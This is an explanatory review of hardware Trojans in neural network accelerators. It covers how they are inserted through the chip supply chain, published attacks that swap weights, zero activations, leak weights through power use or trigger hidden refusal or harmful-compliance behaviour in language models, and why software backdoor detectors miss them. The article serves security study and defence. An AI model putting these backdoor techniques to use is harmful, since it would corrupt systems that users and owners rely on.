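# Hardware Trojans in neural network accelerators and the shortage of research on detecting them

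## What is a hardware Trojan in a neural network accelerator?

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. An attacker can make the change during design, through the design software, or during manufacture, before the chip reaches its user. The chip behaves as specified nearly all the time, but under some rare condition it does something else, such as corrupting a result or leaking a secret.

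A neural network accelerator is a chip, or part of one, built to run the arithmetic of neural networks quickly and with little energy. A hardware Trojan inside one can make a sound model give wrong answers without altering the model. Security researchers studied Trojans in general-purpose processors and encryption chips well before they studied them in accelerators. Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) concluded in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* that fewer detection methods exist for hardware Trojans than for other tampering with neural networks.

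### Weights, activations and logits

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Data enters as numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, the weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a stored offset, and f might simply replace negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. Training sets the weights. During inference, when the trained network processes requests, the weights stay fixed and only the inputs and activations change.

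The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each class, called a logit, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit. Suppose "stop sign" has a logit of 7.2 and "speed limit" has 6.9. Adding 3 to both logits doesn't change the answer, but adding 0.4 to only the second changes it to "speed limit".

### The parts of an accelerator

Almost all of this work is multiplying and adding, so an accelerator is mostly hardware for those two operations. Its core is an array of many near-identical processing elements that work in parallel. The rest of the chip mainly supplies the array with numbers.

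A modern neural network has far more weights than fit on the accelerator chip. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), a review of the security of inference accelerators, describes the usual arrangement. Separate memory chips (DRAM) hold most of the weights and activations, while small, fast on-chip buffers hold the piece in use. A memory controller moves data between the two in blocks, or tiles, and often writes one layer's activations to DRAM, then fetches them again as the next layer's input. A weight therefore passes through several circuits before it reaches a multiplier, and a malicious change to any of those circuits could alter the weight on the way.

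Software called a compiler sets the order of these movements in advance. It takes the trained model, cuts each layer into tiles, decides which processing elements will handle each tile and when, and writes the commands that the chip will follow. Unlike a program on an ordinary processor, which constantly branches depending on the data, an accelerator generally runs its commands without branching. A host processor usually sends the accelerator its jobs, and Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the host can get at the data there without attacking the accelerator.

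Most commercial accelerator designs are secret, but Nvidia has published one, the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator. The survey *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) uses it as a case study. According to the survey, such a chip is worth attacking because it holds valuable model parameters, sensitive activations and privileged control paths.

### Trigger and payload

A Trojan typically has two parts. The trigger is the condition that activates it, and the payload is what it does once active.

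Jain, Zhou and Guin divide Trojans by circuit type in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection*. A combinational Trojan responds to the values of certain signals at one moment. A sequential Trojan contains memory, often a counter, and responds to a series of events or after a delay. An analog Trojan uses a physical quantity, such as electric charge that builds up when a nearby wire switches often and leaks away otherwise. According to Lee and colleagues, most published triggers in accelerators are rare data values or particular input images. Others depend on control activity, such as repeated access to one memory address, which would be unusual in an accelerator because its memory accesses follow a regular plan.

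A chip can pass every functional test and still contain a Trojan, because the Trojan's trigger is rarely activated. Suppose a trigger needs eight signals to have unusual values at once, and each signal has its unusual value one time in a hundred, independently of the others. A random test then activates the Trojan with a probability of one in 10¹⁶. At a billion tests a second, a tester would wait nearly four months on average for a single activation. This figure is only an illustration, since real signals are not independent and real tests are not random. Few published Trojans for accelerators are always on, with no trigger, because normal testing is likely to expose their effects. The known examples avoid this by using a payload that affects only certain images.

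Payloads vary more, and *TrojanLoC* (2025) sorts Trojans into four types by their effect: changed function, leaked information, denial of service and degraded performance. All four are possible in an accelerator. A payload might change the accelerator's function so that a correct model gives a wrong answer, leak weights that may have been expensive to train, or drain the battery of a portable device.

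### Backdoors, faults and flipped bits

Several other things can make a neural network misbehave, and from the outside they may look much the same as a Trojan.

The closest software equivalent of a hardware Trojan is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour stored in a model's weights. An attacker usually plants it by adding doctored examples to the training data or by editing the weights directly. The model then performs normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen answer when a particular pattern appears. A hardware Trojan can have the same trigger and effect, but it is stored in the chip instead of the model. A backdoor is copied with the model file, so it is present on every chip that runs the model, and anyone with the file can examine it. *Evil from Within* (2023) describes a hardware Trojan that researchers put into an off-the-shelf accelerator from the chip company Xilinx.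 All of the manipulation took place inside the hardware, and the model itself was unchanged.

The boundary between hardware and model attacks can be unclear. *HAMLOCK* (2025) divides a single attack between a model and a chip, so that the altered model seems clean until it runs on the altered hardware. The term "neural network Trojan" is also broader than "hardware Trojan". Jin and colleagues use it for five kinds of attack, which work through the training data, the model, individual neurons, software libraries or hardware. A tampered compiler would belong with the libraries. It could do the same damage as a hardware Trojan, but the circuit would be unaltered.

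Unlike an accidental fault, a hardware Trojan is deliberate. A manufacturing defect, ageing or a stray particle can corrupt a number anywhere in the chip, but this usually has little effect because neural networks tolerate small random errors well. One exception is an error in the top bit of a floating-point number's exponent, which can change the number's size enormously. A Trojan's designer chooses where and when it acts, so a small change can have a large effect. This difference is clear in the design but much less so in use, because a user who sees one inexplicable wrong answer has little evidence of which one caused it. *HAMLOCK* notes that a triggered Trojan can pass for a random hardware glitch.

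Other attacks target untampered hardware while it is running. The best known is Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of a DRAM chip repeatedly until the electrical disturbance flips bits in a neighbouring row. If that row holds weights, the model changes. Lee and colleagues report work in which 10 to 20 well-chosen flips reduced a network to random guessing, and another experiment in which about 20 flips took at most 100 seconds. The attacker has to act while the hardware is in use, and the damage is in the stored data, so loading a fresh copy of the weights repairs it until the next attack. A Trojan is inserted before delivery, and reloading the weights does not help because the fault is in the circuit that processes them.

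### From design blocks to a finished chip

Few companies make a chip alone. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), an early paper on the subject, describes an industry in which separate vendors supply design work, ready-made circuit blocks, design software and fabrication, and any of them might have a motive to tamper with the chip.

A company designing an accelerator starts with a specification and a list of parts to buy. Many parts, such as the memory controller or the connection to the host, are standard enough to buy as finished designs, which the industry calls IP cores (for "intellectual property"). A dishonest supplier could deliver a core that already contains a Trojan. The company's own engineers then describe the rest of the circuit at the register-transfer level (RTL), using a hardware description language. This description reads somewhat like a computer program,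 and an insider could add a Trojan to it in a few lines.

Next, synthesis software turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, using a library of small standard circuits called cells. Other software then arranges the cells and wires on the chip's surface to produce a layout, a file of geometric shapes usually in GDS II format. Someone who had tampered with the design software could introduce a change during either step, and the engineers' RTL would still look correct.

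Most design companies own no foundry, so they send the layout to an outside one, which makes masks from it and uses them to print the circuit on silicon. An attacker could interfere at this point without the cooperation of the whole foundry. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) lists the possible attackers: someone who intercepts the file in transit, someone who breaks into the foundry's file storage or submission portal, or a single foundry employee with access to intermediate files.

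Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) tried to rank these opportunities in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They score the threat from a conspiracy of designer, integrator (whoever combines the blocks) and manufacturer at 10. Without the manufacturer the score falls to 8, and without the designer it falls to 6. They consider the designer the most dangerous because a designer knows which input combinations are rare, whereas a manufacturer has to add extra hardware to the layout, which is easier to notice.

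The numbers only indicate an order of severity, as the white paper makes clear. The argument about manufacturers is open to doubt. Dorschel and colleagues studied an attacker who only swaps one standard cell for another of the same width. Foundries also tend to run the production tests, as Jain and colleagues note, so a dishonest foundry would know which test patterns its Trojan had to pass undetected.

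After manufacture, a chip is packaged, tested, loaded with keys and other data, and delivered. Rekhi and colleagues hold that nobody can insert a Trojan into the chip once it is packaged, but they still treat testing as critical because a compromised test stage would let infected chips through. Other papers describe different kinds of later tampering. *SenTrojan* (2026), which deals with sensors, covers assemblers and maintenance staff who replace components or add small circuits to the board around a chip. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) places changes to firmware and configuration mostly in programming, repair and refurbishment, where legitimate reprogramming can mask them. These accounts are compatible if "the chip" means only the silicon.

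### Fixed and configurable chips

All of this describes an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), whose circuitry is fixed for one purpose when the foundry makes it. Many accelerators, especially in research, run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which leaves the factory as a grid of general-purpose logic and wiring. A configuration file turns that grid into a particular circuit. Engineers still write RTL, but the vendor's software converts it into the configuration file, and no layout goes to a foundry.

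The foundry that makes an FPGA usually cannot know which accelerator it will hold, so it is harder to aim a Trojan at a particular accelerator during manufacture, but an attacker may be able to change the circuit for as long as the device is in service. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency for military programmes, lists nine threats to FPGA systems. These include compromised third-party cores, a doctored copy of the design software, counterfeit devices and an adversary who swaps the configuration file on the target. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2023), which covers a higher level of assurance, adds a tenth, in which the adversary alters the vendor's design software while the vendor is still developing it. The equivalent catalogue for ASICs, which NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* dates to 25 August 2026, sorts the threats into 18 categories,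 according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

### What a buyer can inspect

An organisation that designs its own accelerator can search the RTL, the netlist and the layout for Trojans. Someone who buys a finished accelerator is in much the same position as the buyer of an off-the-shelf microprocessor described in *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026). This buyer cannot see the design, add protective circuitry to it, or compare the chip with a trusted specimen. They have only the public documentation and the chip itself, which they can test by supplying inputs and observing the outputs.

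According to Dorschel and colleagues, X-ray imaging can in principle examine the inside of a chip without harming it, but so far it has needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, as its source. Infrared imaging also leaves the chip intact but shows less detail. Electron microscopes can resolve the individual cells, but technicians must first mill or etch the chip down, which normally destroys it, so they examine only a small sample of chips. That sample would include any change to the masks, because every chip made from them would have it, but it might miss a change confined to a few chips.

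FPGA users have an extra option because their circuit exists as a file. Among other things, the NSA recommends checking the cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) of design software and purchased cores, and authenticating the configuration data each time the device loads it. These checks don't show whether the chip itself has been tampered with.

The other approach is to measure a chip while it runs. Its power use, electromagnetic radiation, heat and timing all depend to some extent on what it is computing. These by-products are called side channels, a term that comes from attacks in which an eavesdropper infers secret data from measurements such as a chip's power use. A defender can use the same measurements to look for signs of circuitry that should not be there. In an accelerator, many processing elements work at once, so a measurement always mixes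 their signals.

To recognise unusual measurements, a defender needs a reference for comparison. This is traditionally a golden chip, one known to be free of Trojans, though a simulation of the original design can sometimes replace it. Even between two Trojan-free chips, tiny differences in the dimensions and chemistry of the transistors (process variation) make one run slightly faster or draw slightly more current than the other. A small Trojan may shift the measurements no more than these differences do.

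## How can a malicious circuit change what a correct model outputs?

Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs logits of 2.1, 1.9 and 0.3 for an image, so it predicts class one. If a malicious circuit adds 0.3 to the second logit, that logit rises to 2.2 and the prediction changes to class two. The weights and all the arithmetic before that addition are still correct.

Researchers have built Trojans that work nearly this way. The Trojans in *FINN-Tro* (2026) sit in the last layer of an accelerator, and a counter determines when they change the logits. A wrong number introduced in an earlier layer can carry through to the logits and have the same effect. IEEE's *Hidden Weaknesses* lists neurons, memory interfaces, pooling layers (which condense the data between other layers) and configurable wiring among the places researchers have already attacked.

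A Trojan's circuitry takes up space on the chip wherever it sits. A trigger that has to check every input also uses some power, even while the payload is inactive. When the payload acts, it makes some number inside the chip differ from what the model and the input should produce.

Such a mismatch is easy to interpret near the output. Someone who also ran the example above in software would find that two logits matched and one was exactly 0.3 too high. The last layer also has few neurons, so defenders can examine all of them. For that reason, Raptis, Kling and colleagues (2025), in *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, put their Trojan in an earlier layer.

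### Inside the processing elements

In *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, Joseph Clements and Yingjie Lao considered an attacker in the supply chain who knows every weight, because the trained network is wired into the chip, but has none of the training or test data. The attacker picks one image as the trigger and works out which neurons in a chosen layer must produce different values for the network to get that image wrong. The Trojan then alters only those neurons' values.

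A malicious circuit can change a model's output by altering very few neurons. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Clements and Lao changed the answer for the trigger image by altering an average of 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth layer of a seven-layer network, or about two of 5,880. That was enough to produce any wrong digit, while producing a particular one took 0.39%, or about 23 neurons. In both cases the answers to ordinary test images stayed the same. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, was harder to attack. Attacks on the second layer had to alter more than 200 neurons, compared with fewer than 50 for MNIST.

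All of these numbers come from software. Clements and Lao changed values in a simulated network and only sketched the circuits. Their count of neurons also leaves out the trigger circuit, which would have to recognise the pattern of values that one image produces inside the network. In most accelerators, each processing element computes many neurons in turn, so a Trojan there would also need to identify which neuron the element was working on.

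Raptis and colleagues built a working Trojan for a spiking neural network, in which neurons save energy by staying silent except when they send each other brief pulses, or spikes. The Trojan fits into the area of one neuron and compares that neuron's spikes with a stored pattern that never occurs in the available data. An attacker who has the model can compute an input that makes the neuron produce the pattern. From then on, the neuron fires constantly, whatever the input, and the extra spikes spread through the later layers.

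Raptis and colleagues tried this on an FPGA accelerator that recognises the four suits of playing cards. Accuracy fell from 85% to 25%, no better than guessing, because the network called every card a heart. Before activation, the Trojan added 62 lookup tables (small blocks of configurable logic) to the original 44,704, or about 0.14%, and 1 milliwatt to a power use of 3.516 watts. The infected design had eight fewer flip-flops, or one-bit memory cells, than the clean one because the design software had optimised it differently. A defender comparing totals for two designs would have to allow for such variation. They only simulated the attack on three other tasks, where one badly placed neuron could lower accuracy by 66 to 89 percentage points.

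The checking circuit runs all the time while real neurons are mostly silent, and Raptis and colleagues think that electromagnetic or thermal measurements could detect this difference. After the Trojan is activated, counting spikes should reveal a neuron that never stops firing. Searching for the trigger with test inputs is much less promising. For a network of 1,790 neurons and trigger patterns of up to ten time steps, a complete search would need about 18 million specially computed inputs. Each input took about two minutes to compute, so a single computer would need 70 years to compute them all.

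The processing elements in an accelerator are nearly identical, so someone who photographed the chip layer by layer might also spot one that differs. But Raptis and colleagues point out that an attacker could add the same extra circuit to every core and enable it in only one.

Some tampering does not change the arithmetic. Heidary and Joardar, in *Aging Attack on Systolic Array-based AI accelerators via NBTI-Induced Aging*, swap the inputs of certain adders in a systolic array, a common type of accelerator in which processing elements pass numbers to their neighbours. The sums stay the same because a + b equals b + a, but the swap puts some transistors under more electrical stress, so the chip ages faster, becomes slower and uses more energy. Running ordinary test images on a new chip would not reveal the swap. Detecting it would require finding the swapped wires in the design or observing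 that the chip slows down sooner than expected.

### Between the accelerator and its memory

A Trojan can also corrupt data on its way to or from the processing elements. *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a Trojan in the memory controller. The attacker in this scenario sells the controller as a ready-made block and knows nothing about the model that will run on the finished chip.

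This Trojan first has to find the input image, which makes up only 1.23% of the memory traffic for AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. It does this using the order of reads and writes. Writes bunch together near the end of each layer, and the last layers of an image classifier read far more than they write. Once those layers finish, the next data to arrive must be a new image.

The trigger is an image of a fractal, a pattern that repeats at different scales. Only 8 by 8 pixels pass through the controller at a time, but the pieces of a fractal resemble one another, so a simple circuit can detect one by counting similar pieces. If it counts enough of them, the payload replaces part of each layer's output with zeros before it reaches memory.

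In tests, the fractal activated the trigger every time, even after blurring, scaling, cropping or slight rotation. For 1.28 million ordinary photographs from ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues report a false activation rate of 0.02% in their results table but 0.2% in their text. Adding a second copy of the checking hardware reduced the rate to zero. Zeroing data in every convolutional layer (the layers that pick out visual features) cut accuracy by more than 90%.

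Zhao and colleagues synthesised the trigger circuit to estimate its area, and emulated the damage to the network in software. They estimated that the Trojan takes up 0.088% of the controller's area, but they compared a Trojan in a 28-nanometre manufacturing process with a simulated controller in a 22-nanometre one. Circuits are larger in the older process, so the percentage would probably be even smaller if both used the same process.

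The best place to look for this Trojan is in the stored data, because the activations that reach memory differ from the ones the array computed. If the array attached a checksum to its output, the checksum would no longer match when the data was read back. Looking for zeros would work less well, because many networks produce a lot of zeros in normal operation.

The Trojan in *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan, 2019) replaces the whole input image instead. It is triggered by an unusually high or low value in an intermediate layer. Ordinary images occasionally produce such values, so the attacker doesn't have to supply a special image. The Trojan then feeds the network a stored picture in place of the next image and resets itself. It activated on 20 of 1,000 images. The circuit needed 0.9% more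 lookup tables for one network and 2.1% more for another, which is a large increase compared with the other Trojans here.

An activation rate of 2% is also high enough for testing to reveal the Trojan. A sound accelerator should produce the same output for the same image every time, but this Trojan can make the output depend on the previous image. Running one set of images twice, in different orders, would probably expose it.

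### Replacing weights in a commercial accelerator

The most complete demonstration is *Evil from Within*, by Alexander Warnecke, Julian Speith and colleagues. It addresses a practical problem for the attacker. A company making accelerators usually doesn't know which models its customers will run, and the model may not even exist when the foundry makes the chip. The paper's Trojan therefore contains an empty memory, which the attacker fills later.

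The Trojan is in the circuit that loads weights from external memory. Once the accelerator is in use, the attacker obtains a copy of the customer's model and makes a backdoored version that differs from it in as few weights as possible. The attacker stores the changed weights in the Trojan. Whenever the target model runs, the Trojan detects the memory addresses of the original weights and replaces those weights with the stored ones as they enter the on-chip buffer.

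The team tested this on a real board running an accelerator design that Xilinx sells for its FPGAs. The model was a VGG-16 network that recognised German traffic signs. The trigger was a patch covering 6.25% of the image, and the attack was meant to make the model classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign. The researchers made the backdoor without any training data, using only 30 photographs of stop signs they took in their own city.

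In software, changing seven weights was enough to reach an attack success rate of 90%. But the accelerator stores each weight in 8 bits, and the rounding weakened the backdoor. On the board, the success rate was 78.15% with 30 changed weights and levelled off at about 83% with 40 or more. The 30-weight version enlarged the accelerator's circuitry by 0.24% and added no clock cycles, so the run time stayed the same.

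Accuracy doesn't reveal the Trojan either. The original model classified 97.43% of ordinary images correctly in software and 94.49% after rounding to 8 bits. With the Trojan active, accuracy was still about 94%.

*Evil from Within* says the 30 altered weights are 0.069% of the model's parameters. That percentage matches the final layer alone, which has about 44,000 weights and is the only layer the researchers altered. The whole network has millions of weights, so the true percentage is far smaller.

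A Trojan that is programmed after deployment is especially hard to test for. An ordinary Trojan has a rare trigger that a tester might find, but this one has no working trigger until someone loads the replacement weights. Before then, a laboratory could run every possible image through every possible model on the chip without seeing an error caused by the Trojan. Afterwards, a tester would need the target model, the trigger patch and one of the devices the attacker had programmed. The researchers suggest that an attacker might put the Trojan in every car but activate it in only a few, perhaps during a visit to a workshop.

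The circuit is present from the beginning and includes a memory, logic that compares addresses, and a switch on the path that the weights take. An inspector could look for storage in the design that the specification doesn't require. Once the Trojan is active, the weights in the on-chip buffer also differ from those in external memory. Hashing the model file would not detect this, because the file is correct, so a check would have to examine the weights after they pass through the loading circuit.

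In the experiment, the researchers loaded the replacement weights by updating the FPGA's configuration file, but an attacker with that much access could insert the entire Trojan at the same time. An ASIC's circuit is fixed, so the Trojan would need its own route for receiving new weights. The experiment didn't demonstrate such a route, and it would give an inspector another thing to find. The researchers argue that the design would carry over to ASICs such as Google's TPU, but they didn't build an ASIC version.

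### Leaking weights through the power supply

A payload can also steal a model without changing the answers its owner sees. *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices* (Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, 2023) describes such an attack on analogue accelerators, which store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. The inputs are voltages, so each cell passes a current proportional to its input times its weight, and the currents add up on a shared wire. A converter then turns the total into a digital number.

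The chip's power use normally reflects the combined activity of many converters. When the Trojan detects a certain pixel pattern, it shuts off all the converters except one. The attacker then supplies an image that makes only one memory cell contribute, so the power use depends largely on a single weight. The attacker can reconstruct the network by repeating this for each cell and comparing the measurements with a library of reference traces.

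Wu and colleagues recovered more than 90% of the weights in most of the configurations they tested. One type of memory cell combined with a low-resolution converter yielded only 64.1%, but two more bits of resolution raised this to 97.1%. With 5-bit converters, the copied network's accuracy stayed within 2.65 percentage points of the original's. The study was done entirely in simulation, on a small digit classifier with 400 inputs and 100 neurons in its middle layer. Wu and colleagues added artificial noise, but it is still unclear whether the method would work on a large model or amid the electrical noise of a real chip.

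While the Trojan is leaking weights, nearly all of the converters stop operating, which a power monitor should easily detect. But the attacker can buy one of the devices and measure it in private, where a monitor in another customer's device can't detect the leak. A defender would have to find the Trojan while it is inactive, and in the simulation its power signal then stayed within 1.75 decibels of the clean design's.

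### Outputs other than a class

Many networks have outputs other than a class. An object detector also draws a box around each object, and a driver-assistance system may use the size of the box to estimate distance. In *ShrinkBox*, Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to draw smaller boxes around cars that carried a trigger patch, which raised the average error in estimated distance from 1.67 to 5.51 metres. *ShrinkBox* is a software backdoor, but a hardware payload that changed the box sizes would do the same harm. Checking only the class would not reveal the change, because the detector would still label the object as a car.

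Accelerators that run language models work in two phases. The prefill phase processes the prompt, and the decode phase then generates the answer (*Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference*, 2026). Each decoding step produces one token, a word or part of a word, which becomes part of the input for the next step. Adding a fixed amount to one logit would change a token but wouldn't produce a coherent malicious answer.

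*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) splits the attack between the model and the chip, as *HAMLOCK* did for image classifiers. The attacker supplies the accelerator and prepares the customer's model to run on it, so they can alter both. They add a hidden response to the model that ordinary inputs should not activate. The Trojan in the chip recognises the trigger by comparing up to eight pairs of activations in one layer. It then activates the hidden response by writing a few abnormal values into later layers, and the model produces the malicious answer without further help from the hardware. The altered model is not strictly correct, but it behaves like a correct one on a chip without the Trojan.

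With the attack in place, a trigger in the prompt made two chat models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, refuse harmless requests more than 99% of the time. On hardware without the Trojan, the same altered models refused 3.3% and 9.4% of those prompts. When used to make the models comply with harmful requests, the attack succeeded about 82% of the time.

In another version, the trigger appears only in the model's own output. A user might ask the model to recommend an AI assistant, and the Trojan activates when the model mentions OpenAI. A control signal in the accelerator indicates when the model is decoding, so the Trojan can ignore the same word in a prompt. This version succeeded at least 99.7% of the time, and a filter that screened prompts would not have stopped it.

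The Trojan also made the smaller model refuse 17.4% of ordinary prompts, up from 10.4%. A tester who ran the same model file on a trusted computer and on the accelerator could measure that difference without knowing the trigger. The larger model's refusal rate rose only from 19.3% to 20.4%, and establishing that difference would take many more prompts.

Amgain and colleagues report that the Trojan added four lookup tables and six flip-flops to a design with about 233,000 lookup tables, and raised the estimated power by 0.07%. Comparing even one pair of 32-bit numbers ordinarily takes more than four lookup tables, so the four are better understood as the net difference between two runs of the design software than as the size of the Trojan. Amgain and colleagues note that the totals vary slightly from run to run. They also synthesised the circuit for a much smaller language model than the ones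 they attacked, so the success rates and the hardware figures come from different systems.

### Which attacks have run on real hardware

Only the first two Trojans in the table below have run on a physical device, both on the same type of FPGA board. *FINN-Tro* also ran its Trojan on a board. None of these attacks used a manufactured ASIC. The evidence for the other entries comes from simulation or from synthesis, which can show that a circuit fits and roughly how large it is, but not how it behaves on a chip.

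| Attack | Size | Trigger | Payload | Platform | Test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evil from Within* | 0.24% more circuitry | Patch on the image, once the attacker has programmed the Trojan | Replaces 30 weights | Commercial accelerator design on an FPGA board | Traffic signs |
| Raptis and colleagues | 0.14% more lookup tables | Computed input that produces a rare spike pattern | Makes one neuron fire constantly | Spiking accelerator on an FPGA board | Suits of playing cards |
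| Amgain and colleagues | Net increase of 4 lookup tables | Word in the prompt or in the model's output | Activates a hidden response in an altered model | Synthesised FPGA circuit, with the attack tested separately on larger models | Refusals, harmful requests and negative opinions |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.088% of the memory controller's area | Fractal image | Replaces activations with zeros | Synthesised circuit, with the payload emulated in software | Photographs |
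| Odetola and colleagues | 0.9% to 2.1% more lookup tables | Rare value in an intermediate layer | Replaces the next image | Simulated FPGA design | Digits and small photographs |
| Wu and colleagues | Design limit of 0.5% extra area | Pattern of pixels | Leaks weights through power use | Simulated analogue accelerator | Digits |
| *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* | 0.03% of the neurons in one layer | One chosen image | Changes the output of a few neurons | Software simulation | Digits |

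The percentages in the size column can't be ranked because they are shares of different things. Clements and Lao's 0.03% is a share of neurons, not circuitry, while Zhao and colleagues' 0.088% is a share of the memory controller and would be smaller as a share of the whole chip. The 0.24% in *Evil from Within* depends on how many weights the attacker wants to replace, since each one needs storage. For a detector that measures a whole chip's power use, the relevant quantity is how much the Trojan adds to total power while inactive. Raptis and colleagues put this at 0.028%, based on power figures for their FPGA design, and most of the other papers give no comparable number.

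## Why do detectors of software backdoors miss a hardware Trojan?

Detectors of software backdoors examine a trained model, whereas a hardware Trojan is part of the chip that runs it. They focus on the model because organisations often get their models from outside suppliers, have no access to the training data, and so need a check that works on the finished model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, give this as the reason that TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020, concentrated on models after training.

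Some Trojans, such as the one in *Evil from Within*, leave the model file untouched, so scanning the file will not reveal them. The Trojan in *FINN-Tro* also leaves the file untouched, and it activates after a set number of inferences, so the input contains no trigger for a detector to reconstruct. A software detector has a better chance if the attacker has altered the model as well as the chip, or if the defender can run the detector on the finished device, but how much better depends on what the detector assumes about the backdoor.

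### Reconstructing a trigger

Normally, someone would have to change much of a picture of a stop sign before a classifier mistook it for a speed limit sign. If the classifier has a backdoor, one small patch makes it label almost any picture a speed limit sign. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) finds backdoors by searching for such patches.

For each class, their program looks for the smallest patch that moves images of all the other classes into it. A patch consists of a pattern, Δ, and a mask, m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Applying the patch to an image x gives

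x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

The program adjusts m and Δ to minimise

(error in producing the target class) + λ × (total size of m)

where λ sets how heavily the search penalises large patches.

The program then compares the patch sizes. Suppose a model has five classes, and their smallest patches cover 15, 90, 100, 105 and 120 pixels. The median is 100. The distances from it are 85, 10, 0, 5 and 20, with a median of 10. Wang and colleagues multiply this median distance by 1.4826, a standard correction, which gives 14.8. The first class is 85 pixels from the median size, so its anomaly index is 85 ÷ 14.8, or about 5.7. The method treats a class as infected if its patch is unusually small and its index is above 2.

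In their tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and the clean versions stayed below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 classes in a model that recognises 1,283 people. Reese and colleagues describe this general approach, trigger inversion, as arguably the most successful in TrojAI's competitions. They consider it computationally infeasible for today's large language models because the number of possible inputs is far too large.

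Detectors of software backdoors search the model for a shortcut that sends triggered images to the wrong class. If the chip causes the misclassification instead, the model contains no shortcut for them to find.

### Comparing a model with known backdoors

In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) present MNTD, a method that uses one neural network to detect backdoors in another. They first train a set of models for the same task as the suspect model, some clean and some with randomly varied backdoors. They then train a second network to tell the two groups apart from each model's outputs on the same few inputs, adjusting those inputs during training to make the outputs more revealing. A defender can then run the suspect model on the adjusted inputs and pass its outputs to the second network, without seeing any weights.

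With ten inputs, the method reached an average area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

MNTD detects a backdoor from the slight changes it causes in a model's answers to inputs without the attacker's trigger. Xu and colleagues designed MNTD for software backdoors and excluded hardware Trojans from the scope of their work.

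### Following an input through the layers

Other detectors examine individual inputs while the model processes them. *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents one such method, TED, which uses a small set of clean, labelled examples. At each layer, TED ranks these examples by how closely their activations resemble those of the input, then records the rank of the first example from the predicted class.

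For an ordinary picture of a dog, other dogs should be near the top of the list, especially in the later layers. If the picture carries a trigger that makes the model answer "cat", its activations in the early layers still resemble those of dogs, so the first cat is far down the list. In later layers, the activations move towards those of cats. TED uses an outlier test to find inputs with such an unusual sequence of ranks.

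This requires the outputs of every layer. Anyone with the model file can compute them, but a finished accelerator may not expose them. TED also assumes that the switch from dog to cat happens inside the model. *TED-LaST* (2025) strengthens TED against attackers who disguise the path through the layers, and *TED++* (2025) adapts it for defenders with very few clean examples.

### Disturbing the input

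*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks inputs by blending other images into them. Blending a handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3 and a 0 in turn makes a normal classifier's answers vary a lot. In one example, a small square in the corner made a backdoored model answer 7. When they blended other digits into an 8 with that square, the model still answered 7 every time. The method measures the entropy (randomness) of the answers and rejects inputs whose entropy is suspiciously low.

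Gao and colleagues set the threshold so that the method would wrongly reject 1% of clean inputs. Fewer than 1% of triggered inputs then got through overall. On CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign dataset, the method made no errors on either kind of input.

STRIP relies on a trigger determining the answer whatever else is in the image. Mo and colleagues defeated it, along with other detectors, using a backdoor that affects only one class of image and varies its trigger from image to image. But STRIP needs only inputs and answers, so a defender can use it without knowing whether the fault is in the model or the chip. It could in principle detect the Trojan in *Evil from Within*, because once active, that Trojan in effect makes the chip run an ordinary backdoored model.

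These detectors also miss some backdoors that involve no hardware. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes one that an attacker introduces while compressing a model to use less precise numbers. TED performed poorly against it in most settings, and MNTD's accuracy reached only 62%. So when a detector misses an attack that uses hardware, the hardware is not necessarily the reason.

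### Splitting an attack between the model and the chip

In *Hu-Fu*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2018) split an attack between software and hardware several years before most of these detectors were tested against one. They trained part of a network to give different answers from the whole, and proposed a Trojan that would make the chip ignore the other weights. With every weight in use, their network classified 91.78% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 91.79% for the original. With only the malicious part in use, it confused aeroplanes and cars 92.6% of the time. A version for a different hardware layout did so 70.4% of the time. In a test on a set of YouTube videos, the attack always succeeded in swapping people's identities.

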